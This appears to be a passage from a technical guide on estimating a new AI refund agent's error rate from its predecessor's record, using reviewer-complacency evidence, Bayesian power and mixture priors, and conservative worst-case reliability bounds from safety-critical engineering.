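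### Why long success makes the next error easier to miss

*Complacency* is the tendency to monitor a system too little because it has worked well. Each correct refund is some evidence that the next will be correct, so a reviewer can reasonably think the next check is less likely to find an error. At A's recorded error rate, a clerk who reviews 40 refunds a day meets an error about once a week. If B makes one error in 2,000, the same clerk will meet one every 50 working days on average. It is hard to read the 1,900th correct refund in a row as attentively as the first.

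Users also start checking less thoroughly before they check less often. Experienced developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they treated passing tests as proof of correct code, and an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. These shortcuts nearly always work with a good agent, so its users get little practice in noticing when they fail. In the programming experiment, half of the solutions that passed the automatic checks at the first attempt were wrong, and participants were confident in most of the defective solutions they submitted. Where errors are much rarer, people are even more likely to stop inspecting once a check passes.

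Skill may also decline. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more work an automated system takes over, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. The paper doesn't report an experiment, but its concern fits the finding that programming skill helped people catch defects while experience with agents did not. If refund clerks stop deciding cases themselves, they may gradually lose the knowledge they need to question B.

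Trusting people were better than less trusting people at catching failures in the 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, so complacency isn't simply a trait of trusting people. Time pressure, repetitive work and a long run without errors could make a naturally suspicious clerk complacent too.

Missed errors also make the agent's record look better than it is. Suppose B gets 20 refunds wrong in every 2,000, and the staff notice half of them, so they record 10 errors. If they then relax and notice only a quarter, they record 5 in the next 2,000. Only their checking has changed, but B appears to have halved its error rate, which gives them a reason to relax further.

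The same doubt applies to A. The staff checked all 2,000 of its refunds and found 10 errors, but they may have missed some. If they caught mistakes only as often as the programmers fixed silent defects, A made about 25. Refunds may be easier to check than code, so 25 is probably too high. Before the shop uses A's record to decide how closely to watch B, it could have someone who hasn't seen the first decisions recheck a random sample of A's refunds, including those the staff passed as correct.

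## Counting part of the old record toward the new agent

The shop can't use the staff's trust in B to predict how often B will pay the wrong amount. Suppose a recheck confirms that A made 10 errors in 2,000 refunds. Leaving the credits aside for now, what error rate should the shop expect from B?

Statisticians who design clinical trials face nearly the same problem when they have data from an earlier trial of a similar treatment. They call using such data "borrowing". *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), draft guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, includes borrowing among its examples.

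### Error rates as running counts

A beta distribution is a curve that shows how plausible each error rate from 0 to 1 is. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape. Each error adds 1 to *a*, and each correct refund adds 1 to *b*. The expected error rate is a/(a + b), and the curve narrows as *a* and *b* grow.

The counts start from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every error rate as equally likely and is equivalent to one imaginary error and one imaginary success. Adding A's 10 errors and 1,990 successes gives Beta(11, 1991), with an expected error rate of 11/2,002, or 0.55%.

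The shop could start B at Beta(11, 1991), as if B were A, or at Beta(1, 1), as if A had never existed. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a compromise called the power prior. If the true error rate is θ, the probability of a record like A's is proportional to θ^10 × (1 − θ)^1990. They raise this expression to a power *w* between 0 and 1, which multiplies both exponents by *w*. So each of A's refunds counts as a fraction *w* of a refund by B:

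expected error rate of B = (1 + 10w + B's errors) / (2 + 2,000w + B's refunds)

At w = 0.1, A's record counts as one error and 199 successes. The table gives the expected error rate for three weights. The last two rows apply if B's error rate eventually settles at 2%.

| B's own results | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.55% | 0.99% | 50% |
| 100 refunds, no errors | 0.52% | 0.66% | 0.98% |
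| 100 refunds, 3 errors | 0.67% | 1.66% | 3.92% |
| 1,000 refunds, 20 errors | 1.03% | 1.83% | 2.10% |
| 5,000 refunds, 100 errors | 1.59% | 1.96% | 2.02% |

After B's three early errors, counting A's record in full and ignoring it both give poor estimates of B's error rate. An agent with A's error rate would make three or more errors in 100 refunds only about 1.4% of the time, so the errors are fairly strong evidence that B is worse. If A's record counts in full, the estimate rises only from 0.55% to 0.67%. If A's record is ignored, the estimate jumps to nearly 4%, twice the rate at which B later settles.

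B's own results outweigh A's discounted results after about 2,000w refunds. At 40 refunds a day, that takes 5 days if w = 0.1 and 50 days if w = 1.

The expected rate doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. After 100 error-free refunds, there is a 5% chance that B's error rate is above 0.8% at w = 1, 1.6% at w = 0.1, or 2.9% at w = 0. The expected rate also depends heavily on the imaginary error. If the count starts with half an error and half a success, another standard choice, all three weights give an expected rate of 0.50% after those 100 refunds. The upper limits, which B's error rate has a 5% chance of exceeding, still differ, from 0.8% at full weight to 1.9% with no weight. When errors are this rare, the upper limit is a better guide than the expected rate to what A's record adds.

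Ibrahim and Chen advise repeating the analysis with several weights. In one of their examples, a trial of the drug zidovudine with 823 patients serves as the old record for a later trial with 183. The 95% interval for the drug's effect included zero when the old trial's weight averaged 0.26, but not when it averaged 0.53. If the shop's decision about B also changes between two reasonable weights, the shop needs more results from B.

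### How much weight is best

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that gives the most accurate predictions on average. For a single error rate it is

w = 1 / (1 + 2ND)

Here *N* is the number of old cases, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly, per case, B's true error rate would fit A's results. *D* is zero if the two rates are equal. If A's true rate is 0.5%, the formula gives these approximate values.

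| B's true error rate | Best w | What A's 2,000 refunds count as | The most that any number of A's refunds could count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 2,000 | no limit |
| 0.6% | 0.74 | 1,480 | 5,600 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 280 | 320 |
| 2% | 0.03 | 59 | 61 |

The last column is the most useful. If B makes twice as many errors as A, even a million refunds by A count as only about 320 by B.

The shop would need to know B's error rate to calculate *w*, and wouldn't need *w* if it did. Reznik accepts that the difference between the two agents' error rates has to come from somewhere else. A rough guess is enough, because doubling the best weight reduces accuracy very little. Giving full weight to a large and unsuitable record is much worse. In one of his examples, 1,000 old cases had a success rate of 30% and the new rate was 50%. The avoidable prediction loss was 67.4 at full weight and 3.2 at the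 best weight.

Reznik also shows that using the whole record at a reduced weight works better than counting a smaller sample in full. The shop shouldn't lower *w* as B's results come in, since adding those results already shrinks A's share of the total. But if B itself drifts, for instance because the supplier updates it without notice, B's older results need discounting too.

His exact calculations used success rates between 20% and 50%, so the formula is only a rough guide for errors as rare as A's. It is also designed to predict accurately, whereas a shop would usually rather overestimate B's error rate than underestimate it.

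### Comparing the tasks

Before choosing *w*, the shop should adjust A's record to match B's mix of work. Suppose 1,400 of A's refunds were ordinary returns, with 2 errors, and 600 were claims for damaged goods, with 8. If half of B's cases will be damage claims, A's error rate on B's mix would be 0.74%, compared with 0.5% overall in A's record. Discounting can't make this correction, because *w* shrinks A's errors and successes in the same proportion and so doesn't change the error rate. For the same reason, it can't make up for errors that the staff missed.

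A never issued any credits, so its record has none to reweight. One way to link different tasks is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had answered different questions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies the simplest form of this theory to AI agents. Each agent gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the probability of success depends only on the difference between the two.

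In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimate the difficulty of untried programming tasks from their descriptions, tests and solutions. They score predictions by how often a success gets a higher predicted probability than a failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On SWE-bench Pro, their best method scored 0.76 for new tasks when it had learned from other tasks in that benchmark, and 0.70 when the whole benchmark was new. A model fitted to all the results scored about 0.92. So some knowledge of difficulty carries over to a new kind of work, but much of it has to come from trying that work.

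A single difficulty score also assumes that what is hard for A is hard for B. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests how well results in some languages predict results in another. They predicted the average score in a new language to within 3.2 percentage points, but the error for a particular model was about 6 points. Features of the languages explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how unusually well or badly particular models did in particular languages. The method predicted that Apertus-70B would score 75% in English, but it scored 23%. Even a good estimate of how hard credits are in general could therefore be far off for B.

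### Running B on A's old cases

The shop can learn more by giving B the 2,000 old requests without letting it pay anyone. If B makes the same decision as A in 1,985 of them, the agreement rate is 99.25%, but B could still have made anywhere from 5 to 25 errors, depending on which agent was right in the other 15 cases.

The staff already know which of A's decisions were correct, so they only have to look at those 15. If B was right in six cases that A got wrong, and wrong in the other nine, it made nine new errors and repeated four of A's, for a total of 13 in 2,000. These results are B's own, so the shop should add them to B's counts, and it no longer needs much from A's record on refunds.

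The replayed cases should count somewhat less than fully if live work differs from them. For example, B can't ask the customer a question in a replayed case, and next month's customers may make claims that nobody made to A. The shop also has to remove the old decisions from anything B can read, or B may copy them.

### Shared models and tools

Two agents may share a language model or a *scaffold*, the tools and instructions around the model. Ge and colleagues give each model and each scaffold its own ability score and add the two. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, this method's predictions for combinations that weren't in its data scored 0.93, compared with 0.85 for predictions based only on each task's average success rate.

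The practical advantage was smaller than those scores suggest. Before a new combination had tried any tasks, the estimate of its ability was about as accurate as one based on 10 randomly chosen tasks and little prior information. After roughly 40 tasks, starting with the estimate made no noticeable difference. The method also can't estimate the ability of an agent whose model or scaffold is entirely new. If B has a new model but keeps A's tools, half of the estimate is missing.

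Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict a new model's benchmark scores from those of older models. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying numbers per model accounted for most of the differences in scores. They then predicted the scores of 27 models, using only a few of each model's own scores and the scores of models released before it. The median error was 9.2 percentage points with one of the model's own scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

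Part of that improvement arises only because the scores they revealed to the method count as predictions with zero error. But a few of the model's own results plausibly do help more than results from additional old models, which matches what Ge and colleagues found.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked which old models help. Predictions got worse when they removed models whose pattern of scores was very similar to the new model's, or trained the method only on the oldest models. Removing all models from the same provider had no clear effect by their strict test (p = 0.011 on one measure of error and 0.094 on the other). That is weak evidence of no effect, since similar models from other companies may have made up for the missing ones. Still, a shop that wants to justify a high *w* should compare A's and B's results on the same tests instead of citing their shared supplier.

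None of these forecasts is precise enough for refunds. A forecast accurate to within 5 points can't distinguish an agent that is right 99.5% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, even though the second makes ten times as many errors.

### A weight fixed in advance or learned from results

So far *w* has been a number that the shop chooses before B starts. The shop can instead let B's results determine *w*, so that A's record counts for less if B's results differ from it.

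A robust mixture prior counts part of the old record toward the new agent by combining two beliefs. According to *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (2026), one belief comes from the old record and the other is vague, and the weight on the vague belief is the probability that the old record conflicts with the new situation. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* describes a trial design that puts 50% of the weight on the vague belief.

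If the shop does the same, with Beta(11, 1991) for A's record and Beta(1, 1) for the vague part, B's first 100 refunds would change the balance between the two as follows.

| B's errors in 100 refunds | Probability left on A's record | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 64% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 4% | 5.7% |

A's record keeps substantial weight after three errors but not after five. The vague part gains weight slowly because it treats an error rate of 90% as no less likely than one of 3%, which puts most of its probability on rates that nobody expects. If the vague part covered only rates up to 10%, three errors would leave just 15% of the weight on A's record. So an automatic method still depends on what the shop assumes in advance, and here the assumption that matters is how bad B could plausibly be.

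A commensurate prior works in a similar spirit. It centres B's error rate on A's, and the data determine how far B's may stray.

The shop could also learn *w* by giving it a prior distribution and updating it. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that conflict between the two records can push *w* to zero, but perfect agreement can't push it to 1. If every value of *w* is equally likely at the start, its average rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, even with unlimited perfectly matching data. In the paper's example from two drug trials, the distribution of *w* hardly moved, although the response rates were close, at 70.9% (214 of 302 patients) and 71.5% (193 of 270).

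Reznik thinks the weight should shrink as a large, mismatched record grows, because the number of old cases the weight represents levels off. Reznik does see a fault in giving a matching record less than full credit, because that wastes information.

Errors are so rare that B's early results give little evidence of whether B resembles A, which is a good reason to use a fixed weight at first. A fixed weight also stops a manager who likes B from raising *w* after a bad week. A mixture is safer when B might be far worse than A. The shop can combine the two approaches by setting the mixture's starting weights in writing before B begins.

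### What several earlier agents can add

If A was not the shop's first refund agent, the shop can use the records of A and its predecessors to estimate how much error rates usually change from one agent to the next. A hierarchical model does this by treating each agent's error rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimating the spread of that distribution.

Suppose A was the fifth agent, and the five had error rates of 0.3%, 1.2%, 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.5%. It is easier to work with the natural logarithms of these rates, because then a doubling is the same distance anywhere on the scale. Their standard deviation, τ, is 0.5. If normal curves describe the log rates well enough, the spread translates into a weight:

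w = s² / (s² + 2τ²)

In this formula, s² is the uncertainty about A's log rate, which is roughly one divided by A's number of errors, or 0.1. This makes *w* equal to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. However, some of the spread among the five agents is due to chance in the counts. If each agent's rate were as uncertain as A's, removing the chance variation would raise *w* to 0.25.

The results of Ge and colleagues allow a very rough comparison. Their starting estimates of an agent's ability were off by 0.79 on average, on a similar logarithmic scale. If A's record predicted B's error rate about that well, *w* would be close to 0.1. Programming tasks differ greatly from refunds, but the comparison suggests that a weight of that size is not absurdly cautious.

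The shop can't estimate τ from one predecessor. It can estimate A's error rate from A's 2,000 refunds, and more exactly from two million, but it still wouldn't know how far the next agent's rate will differ. Pawel and colleagues suggest that estimating such a spread takes more data sets, not just more cases in each. Even when B's record is complete, the shop will have only one difference between agents. With two agents, a standard 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.4 to 32 times the observed spread, which is too wide to be useful. With the five agents above, the interval puts τ between 0.3 and 1.4, so *w* could be anything from 0.02 to 0.36.

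So a shop with one predecessor has to assume a value for τ. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* makes the same point about drug trials, where the analyst must supply a prior distribution for the variation between studies. The shop might base its own prior on the error counts of other firms that have replaced their agents, if those firms publish them.

Engineers have proposed hierarchical models of this kind for safety-critical systems in the nuclear industry. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) object that an assessor has to state beliefs about every possible relationship between the systems' failure rates, and that it is hard to show that software systems are similar enough to belong to one group. They prefer worst-case bounds that need only part of a prior. They also warn against using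 the old system's distribution as the new one's prior (w = 1), because this makes predictions too optimistic even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better.

Treating the five agents as draws from one distribution also means that their order doesn't matter. If the suppliers' agents have been improving steadily, the model needs a trend, and five agents are hardly enough to estimate one.

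### What a supervisor's familiarity is worth

Someone who has run the refund desk for years has never seen B pay a refund, so she can't add to B's counts on B's first morning. But she may be able to improve the estimate of *w*. She might know that eight of A's ten errors involved discounted bundles, that B uses the same price table, and that the supplier's last two updates changed more than the release notes listed. The first two facts suggest that B could repeat A's errors, and the third is a reason for a lower *w*.

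Clinical trials also rely on this kind of judgement. According to *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, the weight in a robust mixture is difficult to set because it would depend on how confident the investigators are that the old data are relevant. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that in practice analysts often choose the weight to keep the rate of false conclusions acceptably low, whatever they believe about the old data.

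A supervisor familiar with the agents can easily count the same evidence twice. If she sets *w* high because A made few errors, she counts A's low error rate both in the record and in the weight she gives it. The weight should depend on how similar A and B are. If A had made 100 errors in 2,000 refunds, its record would deserve the same weight for an equally similar B, and would be a reason to watch B closely. Likewise, if B has handled 300 refunds and she feels it is doing well, that isn't a reason to raise *w*, because the results behind her impression are already in B's counts.

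The shop can test whether her familiarity with the old agent helps her predict the new one's error rate. Before each replacement, she writes down a range for that rate, and the shop later compares her range with the measured rate. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents didn't help programmers find hidden defects, so it would be unwise to assume that experience with A makes her good at forecasting B.

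## What an old system's record can prove about its replacement

The shop can use the weight *w* to make a best estimate of B's error rate, but only after somebody has guessed how alike A and B are. That may not be enough where an error can kill. An engineer who replaces a nuclear reactor's shutdown software has to show that the new system is safe even if some of the guesses behind the calculation are wrong. Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much evidence an old system's record provides under that condition. Their assessor needs only two beliefs, about how good the old system is and whether the new one is at least as good, and she assumes the worst about everything else.

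### Two beliefs and the worst case

Littlewood and colleagues measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand. For a reactor's protection system, a demand might be the temperature passing a threshold. For the refund program, a demand is a refund request, and the probability of failure is the error rate.

The assessor's first belief is that the old system, A, has a probability of failure of at most *p*, with a remaining doubt of α. If *p* = 0.001 and α = 0.01, she is 99% sure that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Her second belief is that the new system, B, is no worse than A, and she holds it with confidence *c*.

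A standard Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior for both systems, but infinitely many priors fit her two beliefs. *Conservative Bayesian inference* takes the worst result that any of these priors gives.

Before B has taken any tests, the worst case is easy to work out. If A's probability of failure is at most *p* and B is no worse than A, then B's is also at most *p*. The assessor gives a probability of *c* to B being no worse. In the worst case, all of her doubt about A falls inside that *c*, which leaves a probability of c − α that both beliefs are true. B could then be as bad as *p*, but no worse. With the remaining probability, 1 − c + α, nothing she has said prevents B from failing every time. B's expected probability of failure is therefore at most

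(c − α) × p + (1 − c + α) × 1 = 1 − (c − α)(1 − p)

This holds when *c* is greater than α. Otherwise the two beliefs might never be true together, and the worst case is 1.

With p = 0.001, α = 0.01 and c = 0.9, the bound is 0.111. The assessor is 99% sure that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that B is no worse, yet these beliefs alone can't rule out an expected failure rate of one in nine for B. Most of the bound comes from her doubt about whether B is no worse, since it would fall to 0.011 if she were certain of that, but only to 0.101 if she were certain just of the claim about A.

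The bound is so high because the second belief doesn't limit how bad B can be if it is worse than A. If the assessor could also show that B fails at most once in 20 demands even in the worst case, the bound would fall to 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 0.05, or about 0.006.

### What a few successful tests add

Tests of B can supply much the same information. Suppose B passes *n* tests without a failure. In the worst-case prior, B's probability of failure is *p* with probability 0.89, and some higher value *z* with probability 0.11. Bayes' rule multiplies each possibility by its chance of passing all the tests:

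expected failure probability = [0.89p(1 − p)ⁿ + 0.11z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.89(1 − p)ⁿ + 0.11(1 − z)ⁿ]

The bound is the largest value that any *z* can give. A system that always fails can't pass any test, so the largest value no longer comes from *z* = 1 but from a lower *z*, where the system fails often enough to matter but could still have passed its tests so far.

| Tests of B, all passed | Most damaging *z* | Bound on B's expected failure probability |
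|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.00100 |

The first ten tests reduce the bound by a factor of about 20, and the next 990 reduce it by another factor of about five. Further tests make almost no difference.

The shop can do the same calculation. A made 10 errors in 2,000 refunds, so the shop can be about 99% sure that A's error rate is below 1%. If the head of the desk is 90% sure that B is no worse, B's expected error rate is at most 12% before it pays any refunds, 1.4% after 10 correct refunds and 1.04% after 100. Checking every refund for a day or two would give her most of the benefit that this kind of reasoning can get from A's record.

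### Why the bound has a floor

The bound on B's expected failure probability never falls below *p*, however many tests B passes. The assessor believes that A's probability of failure is at most *p* and that B is no worse than A. These beliefs allow both systems to have a failure probability of exactly *p*, so the worst-case prior can give no probability to lower values for B. Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among values that had some to begin with, so passing tests cannot give any to those lower values.

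Littlewood and colleagues consider such caution unhelpful, and conclude that the assessor should say more about how good A might be. Her strongest claim would be that A may have no faults at all. If A never fails and B is no worse, B never fails either. The worst-case prior must then give some probability to a faultless B, and each test that B passes raises that probability. With a 50% belief that A is faultless, and the other values as before, the bound is 0.00036 after 1,000 tests and 0.000037 after 10,000, and it continues to fall towards zero with further tests.

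To remove the floor, the assessor's probability that A is faultless must be larger than her doubt about B, 1 − c. If she is 90% sure that B is no worse than A but gives A only a 5% chance of being faultless, B could be worse in exactly the cases where A is faultless, and the floor would remain. Belief that a system is faultless is most plausible for simple software that engineers can verify thoroughly. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combines a belief of this kind with the record of operation before a change.

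The refund shop can't use this solution, because A has already made 10 errors. But it can replace the single limit on A's error rate with the whole distribution from the earlier count, Beta(11, 1991). The floor then falls from 1% to about 0.35%, the value that A's error rate has a 10% chance of being below. The figure is 10% because c = 0.9 and the cases in which B is worse could be exactly those in which A's error rate is lowest.

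With this fuller description of A, the bound after 100 correct refunds by B is about 0.60%. The shop can check less cautious methods against this bound, as Littlewood and colleagues recommend. Giving A's refunds a tenth of their full weight produced an estimate of 0.66% after the same 100 refunds, which is above the bound. Counting them in full produced 0.52%, which is below it, so someone who is only 90% sure that B is no worse than A can't defend that estimate as cautious.

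### A certain improvement can make tests less informative

Littlewood and colleagues show that using A's distribution as the prior for B can be too optimistic once B starts passing tests, even if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. This prior seems cautious because it treats B as only as good as A.

For example, suppose A's error rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If B has the same distribution, its expected error rate is about 5% at first. After 100 correct refunds, it falls to 0.10%, because an agent with a 10% error rate would almost never get 100 in a row right.

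Now suppose B's error rate is 1% where A's would have been 10%, and the same as A's where A's would have been 0.1%. B is never worse than A, and its expected error rate before any tests is only 0.55%. But an agent with a 1% error rate gets 100 refunds in a row right about 37% of the time, so after 100 correct refunds, B's expected error rate is still 0.36%. That is more than three times the figure for the agent without the improvement, because a 1% error rate is much harder to detect than a 10% one.

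Littlewood and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for an old system whose probability of failure follows Beta(0.9, 900), with a mean of about one failure in 1,000 demands. If B starts with the same distribution and passes *n* tests, its expected probability of failure is 0.9/(900.9 + *n*). The table compares this with the worst case for an assessor who is certain that B is no worse than the old system.

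| Tests of B, all passed | Failures per 10,000 demands, using A's distribution as B's prior | Failures per 10,000 demands, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| 1,000 | 4.73 | 5.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.089 | 0.263 |

The two methods agree before testing and differ by only 6% after 1,000 tests. After 100,000 tests, the worst case is almost three times as high. (Their results for an assessor who is 99% sure use Beta(1, 1000), so they can't be set directly beside these.)

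The warning matters most for systems that must be extremely reliable and undergo very long tests. A refund desk will rarely get enough refunds right in a row for the difference to become large. It would more likely go wrong by overestimating *c*.

### Where confidence in an improvement comes from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had assigned a number to *c*, and they describe the numbers in their examples as arbitrary. They suggest some ways to choose one. Bug fixes succeed more often than they make things worse, so 0.5 would be a cautious value for a repaired program. For other changes, an assessor could look at how often similar changes have gone wrong.

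The exact value of *c* matters less once B has passed some tests. With p = 0.001 and α = 0.01, lowering *c* from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the bound from 0.111 to 0.51 before testing, but only from 0.00104 to about 0.0013 after 1,000 tests. An assessor who can't decide between these values can run more tests.

Confidence that B is no worse than A also depends on the kind of change made. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes several arguments for believing that B is no worse, some much stronger than others. One of the strongest applies when B is A with an added safety check. B then fails only on requests where A would also have failed, unless the check itself causes new failures. If the shop kept A and added a rule to block any refund larger than the price paid, it could be very confident that the new system was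 no worse at avoiding overpayments.

A weaker argument is that B comes from a better development process. A better process produces better systems on average, but B may be unusually bad for the new process, or A unusually good for the old one. A new language model from the same supplier usually fits this weaker argument better. It may make fewer errors overall and still fail on requests that A handled correctly, so the shop can't argue that B's failures are a subset of A's.

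The shop's own history provides some evidence. The five agents imagined earlier had error rates of 0.3%, 1.2%, 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.5%, so three of the four replacements were no worse than the agent before. Four replacements are too few to support a confidence of 0.9, even if every measured rate was exact.

### "Proven in use" and a change of surroundings

Engineers often face the reverse problem, in which the system stays the same but its surroundings change. They may argue that the system is "proven in use", meaning its good record elsewhere is evidence that it will be safe in the new setting. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, such a record counts only if neither the system nor its conditions of use have changed. Salako and colleagues think this wastes evidence, since a small change rarely ruins a reliable system.

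The same mathematics applies to the belief that the new environment is no harsher than the old one as to the belief that the new system is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues had already pointed this out, and gave an example of how the belief about the environment can be wrong. Engineers reused a guidance component from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, but it was unsuitable for the new rocket's demands, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

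Besides the expected probability of failure, Salako and colleagues calculate how confident the assessor can be that the probability is below a required level. For this, they count failure-free operation in both environments. In one example, a company has tested a self-driving car in City A and wants to use it in City B. The company wants to be 95% sure that the car causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers in the United States. For each city, it is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than that.

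If the company ignored City A, it would need 75.5 million miles in City B without a fatality. The table shows what Salako and colleagues' formula requires if the company is also 95% sure that City B is no more dangerous than City A.

| Miles without a fatality in City A | Miles without a fatality needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
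| 100 billion | about 1 billion |

A longer record in City A reduces the testing needed in City B until the record reaches about 460 million miles. Beyond that, additional miles increase the testing needed, and eventually the company would be better off without the record.

This happens because the company's stated beliefs leave open the possibility that the car is almost perfect in City A and just short of acceptable in City B. The longer the car goes without a fatality in City A, the more likely this combination becomes, because the record is evidence that the car is almost perfect there. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable, and say that experience would not usually support it, but none of the beliefs they formalise rules it out. They advise an assessor who gets an absurd worst case to look for relevant evidence that she left out of her stated beliefs.

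The other end of the table also deserves some suspicion. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 75.5 million miles without a fatality. That record raises the company's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence comes from what the company believed before testing in City B.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied the method to a self-driving car that operates in one city in winter and then in summer. Difficult scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which the paper took as grounds for being 90% sure that summer was no worse. It reports that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. Each old scenario would then be worth roughly an eighth of a new one.

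Their figures need checking, however. After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they report a worst-case confidence of about 0.90 that the car meets its target in summer. A prior built like those of Salako and colleagues satisfies all the beliefs they list and gives only 0.85, so 0.90 can't be the worst case. The step from 14% and 9% to a confidence of 90% is also a judgement, because a drop in difficult scenarios makes it more plausible that summer is safer but doesn't determine how sure anyone should be.

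### Do AI agents meet the assumptions?

All of these bounds are worst cases only over the assessor's priors, and they still assume that her description of the tests is correct. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that the caution is relative, because the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, and a different model of how failures occur can give a less favourable answer. For AI agents, several of the usual assumptions are doubtful.

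#### Independent and representative tests

The formulas treat each test as an independent random draw from the requests the system will receive, but refund requests don't arrive independently. A faulty batch of kettles may produce 50 nearly identical claims in a week, and an agent that gets the first one right will probably get them all right. Those 50 successes are much weaker evidence than 50 successes on unrelated claims.

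In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much the usual assumption of independence can matter for a program in a self-driving car that decides whether to intervene. They compared a model that assumes independence with models in which each result can depend on the one before. The independent model gave the most optimistic answer. In the others, confidence rose with the first successes but eventually fell towards zero as the run without failures grew longer, because a very long run of successes can mean either that the program is reliable or that conditions have stayed easy, and the worst-case prior puts more and more weight on the second explanation.

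Memory also connects an agent's tests to one another. If B keeps notes on customers, a wrong note from Monday can cause errors all week. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) also use a set of priors, and assume that every task starts in a fresh session. They say that this assumption fails for agents whose results depend on one another through memory or tool use, and that such agents need a different kind of model.

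They also object to using benchmark scores to measure reliability, because benchmark questions don't occur in the same proportions as real users' requests. The shop can avoid this problem by testing B on its own incoming refunds, but not by citing the supplier's test results.

#### Tests without failures

The bounds of Littlewood and colleagues apply only while B has made no errors. Makers of safety-critical software can often accept this condition, because they usually repair a system after a failure and assess it again from the start. But an agent as good as A would make at least one error in 1,000 refunds more than 99% of the time.

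If B makes one error, the two beliefs about A and B no longer give a useful bound. They are consistent with B being either faultless, with probability 0.89, or almost always wrong. One error rules out a faultless B, but even if B has got some refunds right, it remains just possible that B is almost always wrong. The worst case therefore returns to 100%, and no number of correct refunds can lower it.

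The shop can fix this by stating a further belief, that B's error rate isn't below some small value. If that value is 0.1%, one error in B's first 10 refunds gives the shop a bound of about 18%, and one error in the first 100 gives about 1.1%. The belief is easy to accept for a refund program, since nobody expects fewer than one error in 1,000 refunds.

Salako and Muhammad found a less obvious form of the same collapse in confidence in the study of the self-driving car program. The program could fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. If the assessor thought it possible that one of these never happened, a single failure of either type made it impossible to regain 95% confidence. An analysis of the same data that ignored the type of failure suggested that confidence could recover after a modest number of further successes. This is a reason for the shop to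 log overpayments and wrongly refused refunds separately.

Researchers have extended conservative inference to data that include failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) did so for self-driving cars because AI systems fail in operation, and the 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad gives a general solution for a single system. Neither combines an old system's errors with its replacement's, though the shop has errors from A and will soon have some from B.

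#### An unchanged task and an unchanged agent

The belief that B is no worse than A compares the two systems on the same set of demands. This belief is reasonable for refunds, but it doesn't help with credits, because A never issued any and the shop has no basis for limiting A's error rate on them. The doubt α is then at least as large as *c*, and the bound stays at 1 even after 10,000 correct credits. To get a bound below 1, the shop has to start with a belief about B's performance on credits, such as being 80% sure that B makes fewer than two errors in 100.

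B also has to stay the same while the shop tests it. Salako and Muhammad limit their results for the self-driving car program to periods between significant software updates or changes in its surroundings. They say that covering such changes requires a more general version of the method. If B's supplier changes the model behind it after 600 refunds, the successes counted so far are the previous version's, and the shop needs a new value of *c* for the change.

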